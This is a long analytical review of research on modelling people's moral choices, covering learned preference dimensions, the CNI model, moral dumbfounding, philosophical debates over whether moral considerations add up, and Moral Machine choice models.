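Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited 450 people online for the dilemma study and another 449 for a parallel study of choices between films to watch. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the dilemma study, 153 people only made choices, 146 also affirmed or removed statements, and 151 also re-rated them. To measure held-out accuracy, the researchers predicted each of a person's 20 choices from the other 19.

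For people who only made choices, *Modelling Human Judgements on Moral Dilemmas with Learned Preference Dimensions* compares the ten learned dimensions with ten random directions in embedding space. For the other two groups, it compares a model that used the edits with one that used the same ten dimensions but only the choices. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What the better-informed model adds | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
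|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dimensions in place of random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Affirming or removing statements | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Re-rating statements | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) |

The "live" columns use the settings that ran in participants' browsers during the study. The "tuned" columns use settings chosen afterwards, including λ and μ. To keep this fair, the researchers chose the settings on four fifths of the participants and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group once. For dilemmas, the tuned settings nearly always gave the edits less influence than the live settings did.

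Affirming and removing can therefore add 4.5 points once other people's data have shown how far to trust such edits. Without that information, a researcher could expect a gain closer to the 1.8 points seen live. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method on a new subject.

The edits helped most when the model had data on only a few choices. With more data, the models with and without edits converged, as expected if the edits act as a prior. This suggests that edits are most useful when a researcher can ask each person only a few questions.

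The procedure could have inflated the gains from editing. The prior averages a person's edits over every choice after which a dimension appeared, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the edits that followed the choice being predicted. Including them would leak part of the answer into the prediction, because each statement depends on the option the person just picked. Affirming and removing statements about films produced no gain, which suggests that any leak was small.

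At the end, participants compared two profiles of their own preferences and rated two predictions, without knowing which model had produced which. On average, they preferred the profiles and predictions that used their edits, for both dilemmas and films. Even people who affirmed or removed statements about films strongly preferred the edited profile, although their edits had not improved accuracy. People like a profile that leaves out statements they have already rejected, so their approval is a poor guide to how well the model predicts their choices.

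### What the gain is measured against

The gain of 8.1 points over random directions shows that the learned dimensions contain something relevant to people's choices, but random directions are a weak baseline, and many other sets of directions would probably beat them too. The learned dimensions account for 15% of the variation among the actions' embeddings, while ten random directions out of 4,096 would on average account for about 0.24%. Each random direction also mixes thousands of differences in arbitrary proportions.

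Principal components analysis is a more demanding comparison. Its first ten directions account for a little over a quarter of the variation, and finding them doesn't require a list of reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the learned dimensions predicted choices somewhat better than the principal components for dilemmas and about equally well for films. Both predicted choices far better than the random directions did.

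Any method that focuses on where the actions differ substantially therefore seems able to achieve much of the 8.1-point gain. The learned dimensions keep that gain, and their names let people read and correct the result. They also account for much less of the variation while keeping the gain, which suggests that some large differences between the texts are irrelevant to people's choices. This is plausible because developers train embedding models mainly to place texts on the same topic close together, so texts about a dinner and a drug company may be further apart than texts about an honest act and a dishonest one.

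The experiment's design may also have favoured the learned dimensions. Before the main task, all participants, including those who would only make choices, answered five practice questions. In each, they judged which of two options had more of a named dimension and were told whether they were right. Someone who has just practised comparing options on privacy, for example, may pay more attention to privacy when choosing afterwards. Adding a comparison group that skipped the practice would show how much this matters.

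The evaluation also lacks a comparison with a single set of weights for everybody. Unlike the hierarchical model of the Moral Machine, weights to words does not use other people's answers to estimate an individual's weights. If nearly everyone thinks exposing a dangerous drug is more ethical than eating a disliked meal, weights estimated from thousands of pooled choices might predict a newcomer's choices better than weights estimated from that person's own 19 answers. The 8.1 points could come mostly from preferences that people share, such as a preference for integrity, rather than from differences between people.

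### How accurate could such a model be?

For real participants, Wojtowicz and colleagues plot overall accuracy but give numbers only for the differences. They do give numbers for overall accuracy in simulated participants, whose results show what to expect if the model is exactly right. Each condition had 50 simulated participants, who each made 20 choices. Each participant's choices depended on only two or three of the ten dimensions, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

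From choices alone, the model correctly predicted 58.7%, 59.0% and 56.2% of the simulated choices about dilemmas in the three conditions, compared with between 52% and 54% for random directions. Even when simulated people have the kind of weights the model assumes, it gets about four choices in ten wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the choices are partly random, and others arise because 20 choices are too few to estimate the weights precisely.

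An accuracy of around 60% after 20 choices would therefore not show whether real people have such weights. Even a perfectly correct model scores that low, so a model that is only roughly correct could score almost the same. Telling them apart would take many more choices from each person, or dilemmas on which the two models make opposite predictions.

The edits improved accuracy more for simulated people than for real people. At the live settings, affirming or removing statements raised accuracy by 3.7 points for simulated people and 1.8 for real people, while re-rating raised it by 5.7 and 1.1. The simulated people knew their own weights and made a mistake only one time in ten. Re-rating helped them more because it conveys more information than affirming or removing, but real people did no better with the more detailed scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people may consistently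 overstate or understate some of their preferences, and note that the live settings were not the best ones. Another possibility is that people were describing the choice they had just made, while the model required information about a lasting preference.

### One dilemma or two?

Wojtowicz and colleagues do not state whether the two actions in each choice came from the same dilemma. Their equations assume that both actions are available in the same context, such as the dinner. But each dilemma in DailyDilemmas has only two actions, doing something or not doing it, so each action has only one possible partner within its dilemma. The researchers describe drawing pairs from a pool of 300 actions according to the distance between their embeddings, to show participants both close and contrasting pairs. Most pairs therefore probably combined actions from different dilemmas, as in the example of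 the drug company and the dinner.

If so, the participants were judging which of two people behaved better, each in their own situation, rather than resolving moral dilemmas. Nobody has to choose between exposing a drug company and eating an unpleasant meal. The employee's real alternative is to keep quiet and keep the job, and the guest's is to admit to disliking the dish. Comparing the employee with the guest is a kind of moral judgement, but it does not require the participant to say which of two conflicting considerations should take priority.

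Mixing dilemmas also changes what the weights mean. Subtracting the embeddings of two actions in the same setting cancels much of the information about that setting. If the settings differ, the contrast between them remains, such as medicine versus dinner or money versus friendship. A weight on financial prudence could then partly reflect how people feel about situations that involve money, regardless of what anyone does in them.

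So the reported gains do not establish that the model can predict whether someone thinks the guest should eat the dish. A simple test would be to fit the weights to 20 mixed pairs, as before, and then ask the same people to choose between the two actions within single dilemmas.

In *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) compare two options within the same situation. They collected more than 100,000 dilemmas, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for advice about their own lives. A language model identified the two options in each dilemma and listed three drawbacks and three benefits of each option. The researchers then used embeddings to score these reasons on 207 attributes that behavioural scientists had already studied, such as making money, being loyal and having friends. People who checked a sample of 100 dilemmas judged 96% of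 the options and 90% of the reasons to be accurate.

They also presented dilemmas to participants, and predicted the participants' choices better with these attributes than with the unstructured text, demographic information or personality. These comparisons are more informative than a comparison with random directions. However, many of the dilemmas are about careers and relationships and are not necessarily moral, and a list of attributes fixed in advance can't include any that earlier researchers never considered.

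### Finding the features first and naming them afterwards

Weights to words starts with reasons in ordinary language and then looks for matching directions among the embeddings. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, work in the opposite order. They use people's choices between two chatbot responses, taken from seven large datasets that developers use to train or evaluate language models.

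The researchers start with the difference between the two responses' embeddings and train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe it with as few features as possible. The network has 32 features for each collection and uses about four for a typical pair. The features are unnamed at first, so the researchers give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe what distinguishes the responses, for example that one of them uses emojis. They keep a description only if it also fits pairs that the language model was not given. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects people's choices, controlling for response length.

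On average, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a language model trained directly on the choices, which is much less transparent. Movva and colleagues also checked the features against explanations that some people had written for their preferences, which the method never used. The study of moral dilemmas has no such check. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the features in use for that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those not in use. A language model judged the matches, but it judged both sets in the same way, so the difference is informative.

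The method can also estimate weights for individuals. People differed most on whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's weight on this feature from up to 16 of their conversations improved a standard measure of prediction by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature and is relative to a model that already accounted for people's average preferences.

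Both methods first look for ways in which the texts differ, and only then test whether these differences affect people's choices. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a method that starts with human judgements instead. An algorithm groups moral scenarios by how people evaluated them, and a language model then describes what the scenarios in each group have in common. The resulting features are more likely to reflect something that people respond to, but the method needs many judgements of each scenario before it can produce any features.

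A feature that predicts choices may not be what causes them. In one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Three quarters of the people choosing described themselves as politically left or centre, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the responses and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A model trained on these choices could learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about it. A moral dimension could mislead in the same way. If secrecy mostly protects wrongdoers in one set of dilemmas, a model fitted to people's answers will give privacy a negative weight and then predict poorly on a dilemma about medical records.

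## Are the learned dimensions people's moral reasons?

A dimension can predict someone's choices even if it played no part in their thinking. Suppose a woman hates gossip because it hurts people. She usually prefers actions that keep private matters private, so a model fitted to her choices gives privacy a large positive weight and predicts most of them correctly. If a colleague asks her to keep quiet about a manager who bullies the staff, the model predicts that she will, because silence is the private option. But her concern about people being hurt gives her a reason to speak up.

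A reason here is a consideration that a person takes to favour an option and that leads them to choose it, whereas a weight only measures how someone's choices vary with a scale. A model that predicts choices well is enough as long as new dilemmas resemble the old ones, even if its weights don't reflect people's reasons. The difference matters when the dilemmas change, or when someone uses the weights to tell a person what they value.

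### Two explanations for the same choices

The distinction is hardest to see when two dimensions are correlated. Suppose that in most pairs of actions, the more honest action is also the more traditional one. The table gives invented differences between the two actions in four pairs, along with the probability of choosing the first action when all the weight is on honesty and when it is all on tradition.

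| Pair | Difference in honesty | Difference in tradition | Weights: honesty 1, tradition 0 | Weights: honesty 0, tradition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Someone picks the first action in pairs 1 and 2 and the second action in pair 3. The honesty weights give these three choices a joint probability of 0.47 and the tradition weights give them 0.48, so the choices don't help decide between the two explanations. The person's choice in pair 4 would help, because its honest action breaks with custom, as when a daughter tells the truth about her father at his funeral.

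The usual penalty on large weights does not solve the problem. Weights of 0.5 on both honesty and tradition fit the three choices about as well as putting all the weight on honesty, and the sum of their squares is smaller, so the penalty favours equal weights. The model would then represent a person who cares only about honesty as caring equally about honesty and tradition, and would give even odds on pair 4.

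Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how much their ten dimensions overlap. The other nine account for only 4% of the variation in moral integrity and 24% in efficiency, the dimension that overlaps most. This is much less overlap than in the example. But the check covers pairs drawn at random from all 300 actions, and each participant saw only 20 pairs. In a sample that small, two unrelated dimensions will often have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative. The check also cannot detect overlap with considerations missing from the list, such as the hurt that gossip causes.

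### What is on the list and what is missing

The ten dimensions leave out harm, fairness and rights but include efficiency, creativity and financial prudence, which would be as useful for non-moral choices. One possible cause is the selection rule, which may have discarded a scale for harm because it varied less across the texts.

The instructions to the language model may also have contributed. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked it for reasons that each "identify a single preference or taste", and their sample answers included a liking for satirical humour and for slow-building tension. They used the same instructions for dilemmas, films and wines. They had also written a version that asked for reasons rooted in people's values and life experiences, but did not use it in these studies. The language model then had to condense the reasons into dimensions that "different people value differently".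 Nearly everyone opposes cruelty, so a cruelty scale would meet that requirement poorly even if cruelty decided many verdicts. The requirement makes sense for finding out how people differ, but it can screen out reasons that people share.

Moral integrity is the most plainly moral name on the list, and its high end combines honesty, personal ethics and consistency. The description of a typical person at the low end is "Someone who prioritizes outcomes over ethical consistency." A doctor who lies to save a patient's life, because they believe saving lives matters more than telling the truth, might fit that description while acting on firm principles.

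The dimensions could be people's moral reasons even though they account for only about 15% of the variation among the embeddings. Two long stories might differ only in whether someone broke a vase deliberately or by accident. That difference would have little effect on the embedding but could determine the verdict.

The question's wording, "more ethical or understandable", also allows people to favour an option they sympathise with but don't consider more ethical. If someone favours a worker's silence only because protecting the family's savings is understandable, a positive weight on financial prudence would reflect sympathy rather than a moral reason.

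Moral reasons written by a language model also call for caution, because they can be fluent yet differ systematically from the ones people give. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 language models and had a language model sort the justifications into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86% fell into the top two stages, which involve abstract principles, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The stage barely changed between a dilemma about a runaway trolley and one about stealing food, and some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. These results may not carry over to the model that helped to build the ten dimensions, because it was imagining other people's reasons, whereas the models in the study were justifying their own answers.

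### What participants endorsed

Part of this criticism has a good answer, because everyday dilemmas often depend on ordinary considerations. A parent who spends the rent money on a holiday wrongs the children, so financial prudence can be a moral matter. Efficiency can be one too, if people die because an ambulance service is slow. Whether a consideration matters morally depends on the situation, so we can't judge this from its name alone.

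Participants also seemed to think the results described them. On a six-point scale, they preferred the profiles that used their edits by an average of 0.47 points if they had affirmed or removed statements and 0.64 points if they had re-rated them. The preferences were stronger for films, at 1.07 and 1.37 points.

This is weak evidence that the dimensions were their reasons. Both profiles used the same ten names, so participants could say which was better but not that neither captured their reasons. They could remove a statement about privacy but could not add one about cruelty. The preference of 1.07 came from the film group whose edits did not improve prediction. People who only made choices did not compare profiles. They rated the predictions from the learned dimensions above those from random directions, but someone can agree with a prediction and reject the explanation behind it.

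A better test would be to ask people to explain their choices in their own words before they see the dimensions' names, and then check whether the explanations match the dimensions with large weights. Movva and colleagues made a similar comparison for chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions may carry over biases from the language model, and that they did not compare the dimensions with an independent list of values.

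### Starting from a theory

The best-known list of moral concerns in psychology comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed. It holds that moral concerns across cultures grow out of a few foundations, usually given as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Among the learned dimensions, social harmony resembles loyalty and tradition adherence resembles authority, but none corresponds to care, fairness or purity. The theory also has gaps, as it has no separate foundation for honesty or for keeping promises.

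Taking the dimensions from a theory makes them more likely to be moral ones, but it does not show which of them influenced a particular person's judgement. Someone who condemns a son for selling his father's war medals might be thinking of loyalty, authority or fairness. To tell which, a researcher has to change one consideration while holding the others fixed.

The CNI model, from Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, does this for three influences: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). It relies on four versions of each dilemma. In an example from Gawronski and Ng, a hospital director in a developing country has a patient, a foreign student with a contagious virus and an immune deficiency. In two versions, the director could give her a drug that stops the virus from spreading but kills her, which a norm forbids. In the other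 two, the director could take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment she needs to survive, which a norm requires, although the virus may spread. In one version of each pair the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in the other it causes only stomach cramps. This determines whether acting does more good than harm.

In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) gave people 12 stories of this kind, each in all four versions, and asked whether the action was acceptable. The last column shows how often 549 of these people approved, averaged over the stories.

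| Version | Proposed action | Virus | Norm | Benefits of acting | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the lethal drug | Deadly | Forbids it | Greater than costs | 41% |
| 2 | Give the lethal drug | Cramps | Forbids it | Smaller than costs | 15% |
| 3 | Send her home | Cramps | Requires it | Greater than costs | 83% |
| 4 | Send her home | Deadly | Requires it | Smaller than costs | 56% |

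In the model, an answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person opts for inaction with probability I and for action otherwise. The probabilities of approving the action in the four versions are therefore:

p1 = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p2 = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p3 = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

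p4 = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

C equals both p1 − p2 and p3 − p4. In the table these differences are 0.26 and 0.27, and the average of the unrounded figures is 0.26. The model requires the two differences to be equal, so comparing them also tests the model, and the data are consistent with it. The norm changes between versions 1 and 3 and between versions 2 and 4, so the differences between p1 and p3 and between p2 and p4 should both equal (1 − C)N. They are 0.42 and 0.41, and dividing their average by 0.74 gives an N of 0.56. Since p2 is 0.15, 1 − I is 0.15 / (0.74 × 0.44), or 0.46, and I is 0.54. An I of 0.5 would mean no general preference, so these people leaned slightly towards inaction.

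### What the separation reveals

Most research on the trolley problem uses only dilemmas like version 1, where approval could reflect any of the three influences. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared 89 young people who scored high on a test of internet addiction with 38 who scored low. The high scorers accepted the action in 54% of version 1 dilemmas, against 38% for the low scorers. In the CNI model, the high scorers were much less sensitive to norms (0.20 compared with 0.36), but their sensitivity to consequences was not significantly different, so their higher approval is not good evidence of greater concern for the common good. The study is small, but the studies that Gawronski and Ng reviewed show a similar pattern for psychopathy. People high in psychopathy more often choose to sacrifice one person for five, even though they are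 less sensitive to both norms and consequences.

Some evidence suggests that N captures more than how people answer questionnaires. Gawronski and Ng describe two studies in which people predicted 70 simulated coin tosses and could lie about how many they got right. In one study the best scores earned a bonus, and in the other every correct prediction earned money for charity. People with a higher N cheated less in both.

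But the estimates depend on an arbitrary choice of order. The model puts consequences first, so norms come into play only if consequences have not already determined the answer. Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, object to this fixed order, arguing that people who considered the two in sequence would never feel torn. Putting norms first fits the data equally well, but with the percentages in the table, N falls from 0.56 to 0.41 and C rises from 0.26 to 0.45. Norms go from seeming to count about twice as much as consequences to seeming to count slightly less. The model is therefore not a sound basis for deciding which matters more to people. Comparisons between groups are safer. When Gawronski and colleagues reanalysed their original experiments with norms first, all the results held. Liu and Liao avoid the problem by treating the two influences in parallel, which gives a C of 0.26 and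 an N of 0.41.

Critics also point out that the model needs answers that go against both the norm and the better outcome, such as approving a lethal drug to prevent stomach cramps, to estimate I. They call these answers "perverse". Gawronski and Ng dislike the word because a person may simply be reluctant to intervene, but they accept that the estimates break down for someone who never answers this way. In the table, 15% of answers to version 2 and 17% of answers to version 3 went against both. Inattentive participants would also give such answers.

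The most relevant criticism here is that participants often disagree with the researchers about which versions involve a norm or a net benefit. Gawronski and Ng reply that N measures whether answers conform to a rule, not whether people have the rule in mind. Someone who refuses to give the lethal drug out of pity for the student raises N as much as someone who thinks "do not kill". This defence of the model is fair, but it implies that N, like the weight on privacy, does not identify a reason.

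The CNI model still has an advantage over the learned dimensions, because researchers test its factors by changing the dilemmas. Changing a deadly virus to a mild one changes people's answers, so the stakes influence them. The evidence for norms is less clear, because changing the norm also changes the proposed action. A researcher could test a learned dimension in the same way, for example by rewriting the drug-company dilemma so that the employee can report the hidden side effects anonymously. If that never changes a participant's verdict, public exposure was probably not their reason.

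This control limits the model to norms about harm and care. Gawronski and Ng report that liberals were slightly more sensitive to consequences than conservatives (a correlation of about 0.12) and that the two groups did not differ on norms. Proponents of moral foundations theory expect liberals and conservatives to disagree mainly about loyalty, authority and purity, which these dilemmas were not designed to measure.

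### Do people know their own reasons?

Learned weights may not identify people's moral reasons, and asking people may not either. In interviews, Haidt and colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception, and are glad they did. Most students condemned it. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out the harms they mentioned, many admitted that they could not explain their verdict but kept to it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and argued that people usually judge by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards.

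Critics think the students had reasons that the interviewer refused to accept. Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people doubt that the siblings would come to no harm. Someone who accepts that they would be unharmed can still object to the risk, just as one can blame a drunk driver who gets home safely. A person who thinks incest is wrong in itself also has a reason, though nothing further to support it. According to *Awareness of Unawareness*, some philosophers take a middle position, in which intuition triggers a judgement and the person then endorses it after more or less conscious reflection.

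In three experiments with 917 people, Ng and colleagues found that looking for reasons before answering changed moral judgements, which should not happen if reasons were only afterthoughts. Some participants had to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and others had to trust their gut reactions. Thinking about reasons raised N in every experiment (from 0.56 to 0.61 in the combined data) but had no consistent effect on C or I. In the third experiment, another group had to think about their intuitions, and their N did not rise. The groups took about equally long, so extra time does not explain the effect.

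Approval fell by only about two percentage points when the norm forbade the action, and rose by about the same amount when the norm required it. Ng and colleagues did not record what people were thinking, so participants may have considered all kinds of reasons. Also, only the people who thought about reasons expected to explain themselves later. They may have chosen answers that would be easier to defend, and Ng and colleagues note that people look more favourably on those who follow norms. Either way, asking for reasons can change the judgements that a researcher wants to explain. That could also happen when participants correct statements about their values after every choice.

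Outside morality, people can describe fairly well how they weigh different attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or films with nine listed attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Excluding people who had relied on a single attribute lowered the correlations only slightly. Observers who saw all of a person's choices guessed the weights less accurately than the person reported them, so people were not just inferring their weights from their own choices. For moral choices, researchers have collected people's own accounts of how they decide who should get a kidney.

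The correlation was lower for parents choosing schools. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the importance that parents said they gave to seven attributes had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the weights fitted to their choices. Using their stated weights would have changed 16% of the choices. But the two correlations measure different kinds of knowledge. Morris and colleagues tested whether a person knows which attributes matter more to them than other attributes. The correlation for parents measures, for each attribute, whether parents who say they care more about it do care more than other parents. Someone may know that they care more about honesty than privacy without knowing whether they care more about privacy than most people do. A statement such as "You prioritize privacy" could mean either comparison.

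## Do moral considerations add up?

A statement such as "You prioritize privacy" also implies that privacy carries the same weight in every dilemma. Additive models assume this about all their features. For the mountain rescuer, a broken promise lowers an option's utility by 1.2, whether the rescuer made the promise freely to a child or under threat to a blackmailer.

Philosophers have long doubted that values simply add up. In 1903, G. E. Moore warned that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists. Philosophers after Moore raised the same doubt about right and wrong. They argue from judgements about particular cases, so if most people share those judgements, a choice model must be able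 to reproduce them.

### The bathtub and the boulder

In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men behave equally badly, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

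Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases. To draw one, Rachels has to assume that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan traced this assumption to a deeper one, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor.

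Other pairs of cases suggest the opposite. In an example from *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, you are driving two injured people to hospital when you see a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is stuck on the hillside. If you stop to free him, the two will die, and it seems clearly permissible to drive on. In another version, the boulder blocks the road, and you can only get through by pushing it onto Charlie. That seems clearly wrong, although in both versions Charlie dies and the two injured people live.

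Suppose an additive model has a weight, k, for killing someone instead of letting them die. Smith and Jones have everything else in common, so their utilities differ by k, as do those of pushing the boulder and driving on. No single value of k fits both pairs of verdicts, because a k of zero makes pushing the boulder no worse than driving on, while a large negative k makes Smith much worse than Jones.

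A model in which considerations affect each other can fit these judgements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a death counts 10 against whoever causes or allows it, and that saving two other people cancels 9 of this for someone who lets a person die but only 2 for someone who kills. Greed cancels nothing, so Smith and Jones both score 10, while driving on scores 1 and pushing the boulder scores 8. This resembles the philosopher Warren Quinn's view that killing is harder to justify than letting die, although an unjustified killing need not be worse than an unjustified letting die. Frances Kamm generalises the point in her Principle of Contextual Interaction, which holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

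Kamm also doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. If killing one of them could bring the child back to life, Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Their shared malice may hide a difference between them. Richard Trammell compared this to adding green persimmon juice to each of two wines and finding that they taste the same. A researcher who asks people to rate each man separately could miss the difference, because both ratings would be near the bottom of the scale. Asking which man behaved worse would be a more sensitive test.

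Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, concludes instead that when pairs of cases conflict, at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. That could save the view that moral considerations add up, but it does not help a model of how people judge, because such a model must predict mistaken verdicts too.

### Reasons that lose or reverse their force

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always count in the same direction, though others may outweigh them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. An additive model makes stronger assumptions than Ross's theory, because a promise must count by the same amount each time and a formula determines the overall verdict.

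Jonathan Dancy rejects even the part that Ross accepted. In one of Dancy's examples, someone borrows a book and then discovers that the lender stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all, not even an outweighed one. Other facts can strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves. Garrett Cullity discusses a middle position in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, on which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way.

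A consideration can also reverse its force. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for virtuous people to be happy and for vicious people to be unhappy. Let V be 1 for a virtuous person and 0 for a vicious one, and let H be 1 for a happy person and 0 for an unhappy one. An additive model has only one weight for happiness, which cannot be both positive and negative. Multiplying the two features together solves the problem. With invented weights:

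U = (1 × V) − (1 × H) + (3 × V × H)

For a vicious person, the last term is zero, and happiness lowers the utility from 0 to −1. For a virtuous person, happiness raises it from 1 to 3. The product V × H is an interaction term, and its weight measures how much one feature changes the effect of the other.

### Two ways to rescue the sum

Defenders of additivity can reply that the modeller has chosen the wrong features. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, discusses an example from John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Take an extreme version, in which one should run if it is neither hot nor raining, or if it is both. If running has a utility of c on a cool, dry day, and heat and rain have weights of h and r, an additive model needs

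c > 0 and c + h + r > 0

c + h < 0 and c + r < 0

Adding the two conditions on each line shows that 2c + h + r must be both above and below zero, so no weights can satisfy all the conditions. But the runner's real concern is arguably discomfort, and a model with a single dimension for discomfort could fit these preferences. The borrowed book can be handled similarly. If the feature is "returns property to its rightful owner" instead of "returns a borrowed item to the lender", the theft no longer creates an exception. Keeling notes that Roger Crisp thinks moral theory should look for the features that do add up.

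Redescribing features can always restore additivity if one can divide things up in any way. Brown shows how to do this with statements that rule out possibilities. In the example from Kant, "not both virtuous and happy" gets a value of −2, "not both virtuous and unhappy" gets 0, "not both vicious and unhappy" gets 1, and "not both vicious and happy" gets 2. The last three statements are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their values add up to 3, as before. The totals for the other three kinds of person are also correct.

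This guarantee is not much use to a modeller, because it takes four numbers to reproduce four values, and those numbers don't predict the value of a combination that nobody has judged yet. A better description, such as "rightful owner", carries over to new cases. But somebody has to think of it and then decide who the rightful owner is in each dilemma, which may be the hard part of the moral question.

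Adding interaction terms requires less insight, but the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Weights to Words uses ten dimensions, which can form 45 pairs and 120 triples, but each participant made only 20 choices. Agrawal and colleagues described each Moral Machine dilemma with 42 numbers, which can form 861 pairs and 11,480 triples.

### Fifteen million pedestrian dilemmas

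*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports the largest test of whether an additive model is good enough. It compares three choice models on the 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each model uses the same weights for everyone.

The "utilitarian" model adds up the utilities of the characters on each side:

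v(side) = Σ u(i) × l(i)

Here u(i) is the utility of one character of type i, such as a girl or a dog, and l(i) is the number of them on that side. The name is imprecise, since a utilitarian would not normally consider a doctor intrinsically more valuable than a homeless person.

The "deontological" model ignores who the characters are and looks only at whether certain principles apply:

v(side) = Σ λ(m) × f(m)

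The feature f(m) is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 if not, and λ(m) is the principle's weight. One of the two principles penalises a side if the car has to swerve to save it, and the other penalises a side whose pedestrians are crossing illegally.

The hybrid model adds the two together and has 22 weights:

v(side) = Σ u(i) × l(i) + Σ λ(m) × f(m)

All three use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between the two sides' totals into a probability.

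The researchers also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers on the same information. Such a network can learn almost any pattern, including interactions nobody has thought of. They trained every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The choice models predicted better than the network in small samples, but the network predicted better in large ones. This means that people's answers contained regularities that the hybrid model could not represent.

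### Finding the errors without chasing noise

The obvious way to improve the hybrid model would be to look at the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with the network's predictions instead. Let f be the true share of people who would choose one side in a dilemma, g the model's prediction, and y the share in the data, which is f plus some random noise. Then, on average,

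(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A large error can therefore come from a bad model or from noisy data. With so many dilemmas, some will be very noisy, and these tend to end up at the top of a list of errors.

In the dilemma at the top of the researchers' list, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5%, and the network 16.8%. The researchers found 44 similar dilemmas, and in each one between 11% and 26% of people killed the humans. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference if the 649 answers were independent, so a recording error or repeated clicking by a few visitors is more likely. In either case, changing the model to fit this dilemma would have made it worse.

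The network is a better guide here because it learns from similar dilemmas as well as the one in question. Comparing a model with the network shows the model's true errors more clearly than comparing it with the data, as long as the network's own errors are small relative to the noise. Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data for this once the network predicted better than the choice models.

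If one unusual combination of characters really changed people's verdicts, but no similar dilemma showed the same pattern, the network would probably treat the effect as noise and smooth it away. If Dancy is right, we should expect such exceptions.

### What the extra terms added

The largest disagreements between the hybrid model and the network involved humans and animals. In one dilemma, saving a human who was crossing illegally meant swerving into an animal that was crossing legally. Of 2,541 people, 30% let the human die. The network predicted 27%, but the hybrid model predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in utility between the human and the animal.

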